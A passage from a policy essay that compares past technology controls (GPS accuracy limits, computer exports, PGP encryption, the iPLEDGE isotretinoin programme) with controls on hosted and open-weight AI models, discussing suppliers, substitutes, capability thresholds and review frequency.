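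|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCs and smartphones at work | Many | Hard to copy, but easy to buy | Many brands | Yes, once the device connects to company systems | Support, data and email |
| Degraded GPS signal | One for the signal, many for corrections | Easy, since one station can correct many receivers | Differential GPS and GLONASS | No, because receivers only listen | Nothing for civilians |
| Fast computers | A few manufacturers, but many dealers | Hard at first, easier with clusters | Clusters of ordinary machines | Yes for huge machines, rarely for small ones | Nothing beyond permission to buy |
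| Encryption | Anyone able to write the software | Very easy | Hundreds of foreign products | Messages may be visible, but copying is not | Nothing |
| Isotretinoin | Four manufacturers when iPLEDGE began | Hard without a chemical plant | Few for severe acne | Prescriptions yes, behaviour at home no | A reliable supply of the drug |

Having few suppliers makes a technology easier to control, but it isn't enough. The US government was the only supplier of the GPS signal and still lost control of civilian accuracy, because others could sell corrections that restored it. Controls lasted better where people had to keep coming back for something they wanted, such as next month's pills or today's email, than where a single download was enough, as with PGP.

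Ordinary users also weakened several controls unintentionally, by creating demand. Sailors who wanted to find a harbour created a market for GPS corrections, and office workers who wanted faster computers paid for the chips that went into clusters. Similarly, people who use open-weight models for paperwork make it profitable to host them. Demand for isotretinoin has not had this effect, because acne patients can't easily make the drug and a new legal supplier has to join the register.

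Counting the controls that held doesn't give a reliable success rate, because well-known cases tend to be dramatic and people write little about restrictions that worked quietly. Adding nuclear material or music piracy to the list would change the count. Even if five cases had been chosen at random and two had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 5% to 85%. "Success" is also ambiguous, since iPLEDGE succeeds at registering patients but often fails to prevent pregnancies.

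### How far AI resembles them

Hosted AI most resembles isotretinoin, because a few companies supply the most capable models, users have to return for every request, and the supplier can refuse. A hosted provider has more control than iPLEDGE in one respect, because it can see what users ask the model to do, whereas a pharmacy can't see what happens after a patient goes home.

In other respects its control is weaker. All the isotretinoin manufacturers use the same register, so a patient who fails the checks can't simply switch brands. Anthropic and OpenAI run separate programmes, so an applicant rejected by one can try the other. A doctor who prescribes isotretinoin can also lose their licence, while a chatbot account usually has no independent professional responsible for it. And a rival can train a model on another model's answers, whereas nobody can make more isotretinoin by studying a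 pill.

Open-weight models are closer to encryption software, because nobody can recall the copies. A government that tried to withdraw a popular open-weight model would face much the same problem as the officials who tried to keep PGP inside the United States.

One programmer could write PGP, and it ran on an ordinary PC. Training a leading AI model, by contrast, costs many millions of dollars, and running the largest open-weight models takes at least eight specialised chips. Fewer developers can therefore introduce a powerful model, and a government could set rules for them before they publish anything. The chips are physical objects, so the history of computer exports is also relevant to the largest models.

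Encryption software also stays useful longer than AI models do. A well-designed program from the 1990s with a long enough key can still protect a message today, so PGP's first users had little need for a better version, whereas a downloaded AI model soon falls behind newer ones. Each release of weights is therefore a separate decision, since publishing one model doesn't give users the next one.

Goodman and colleagues' test also applies to AI, with capability in place of computing speed. Restricting a model can deny someone a use only if freely available models cannot already support it. GLM-5.3 can turn published Firefox fixes into attacks, so restricting closed models can no longer prevent such attacks. Restrictions may still be effective for models that could break into a well-defended power grid without human help.

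AI capability is harder to measure than computer speed, which was itself difficult to measure. By 2000, government and industry experts had told GAO that Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second) were an outdated measure of what a computer could do. A single score would be even less useful for AI, because a model may be excellent at finding software flaws but poor at carrying out a long intrusion.

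Reviews would also need to be more frequent. Goodman and colleagues recommended reviewing the limits on computers at least once a year, but open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking by only about four to seven months. A restriction that passed the test in January could fail it well before the next annual review.
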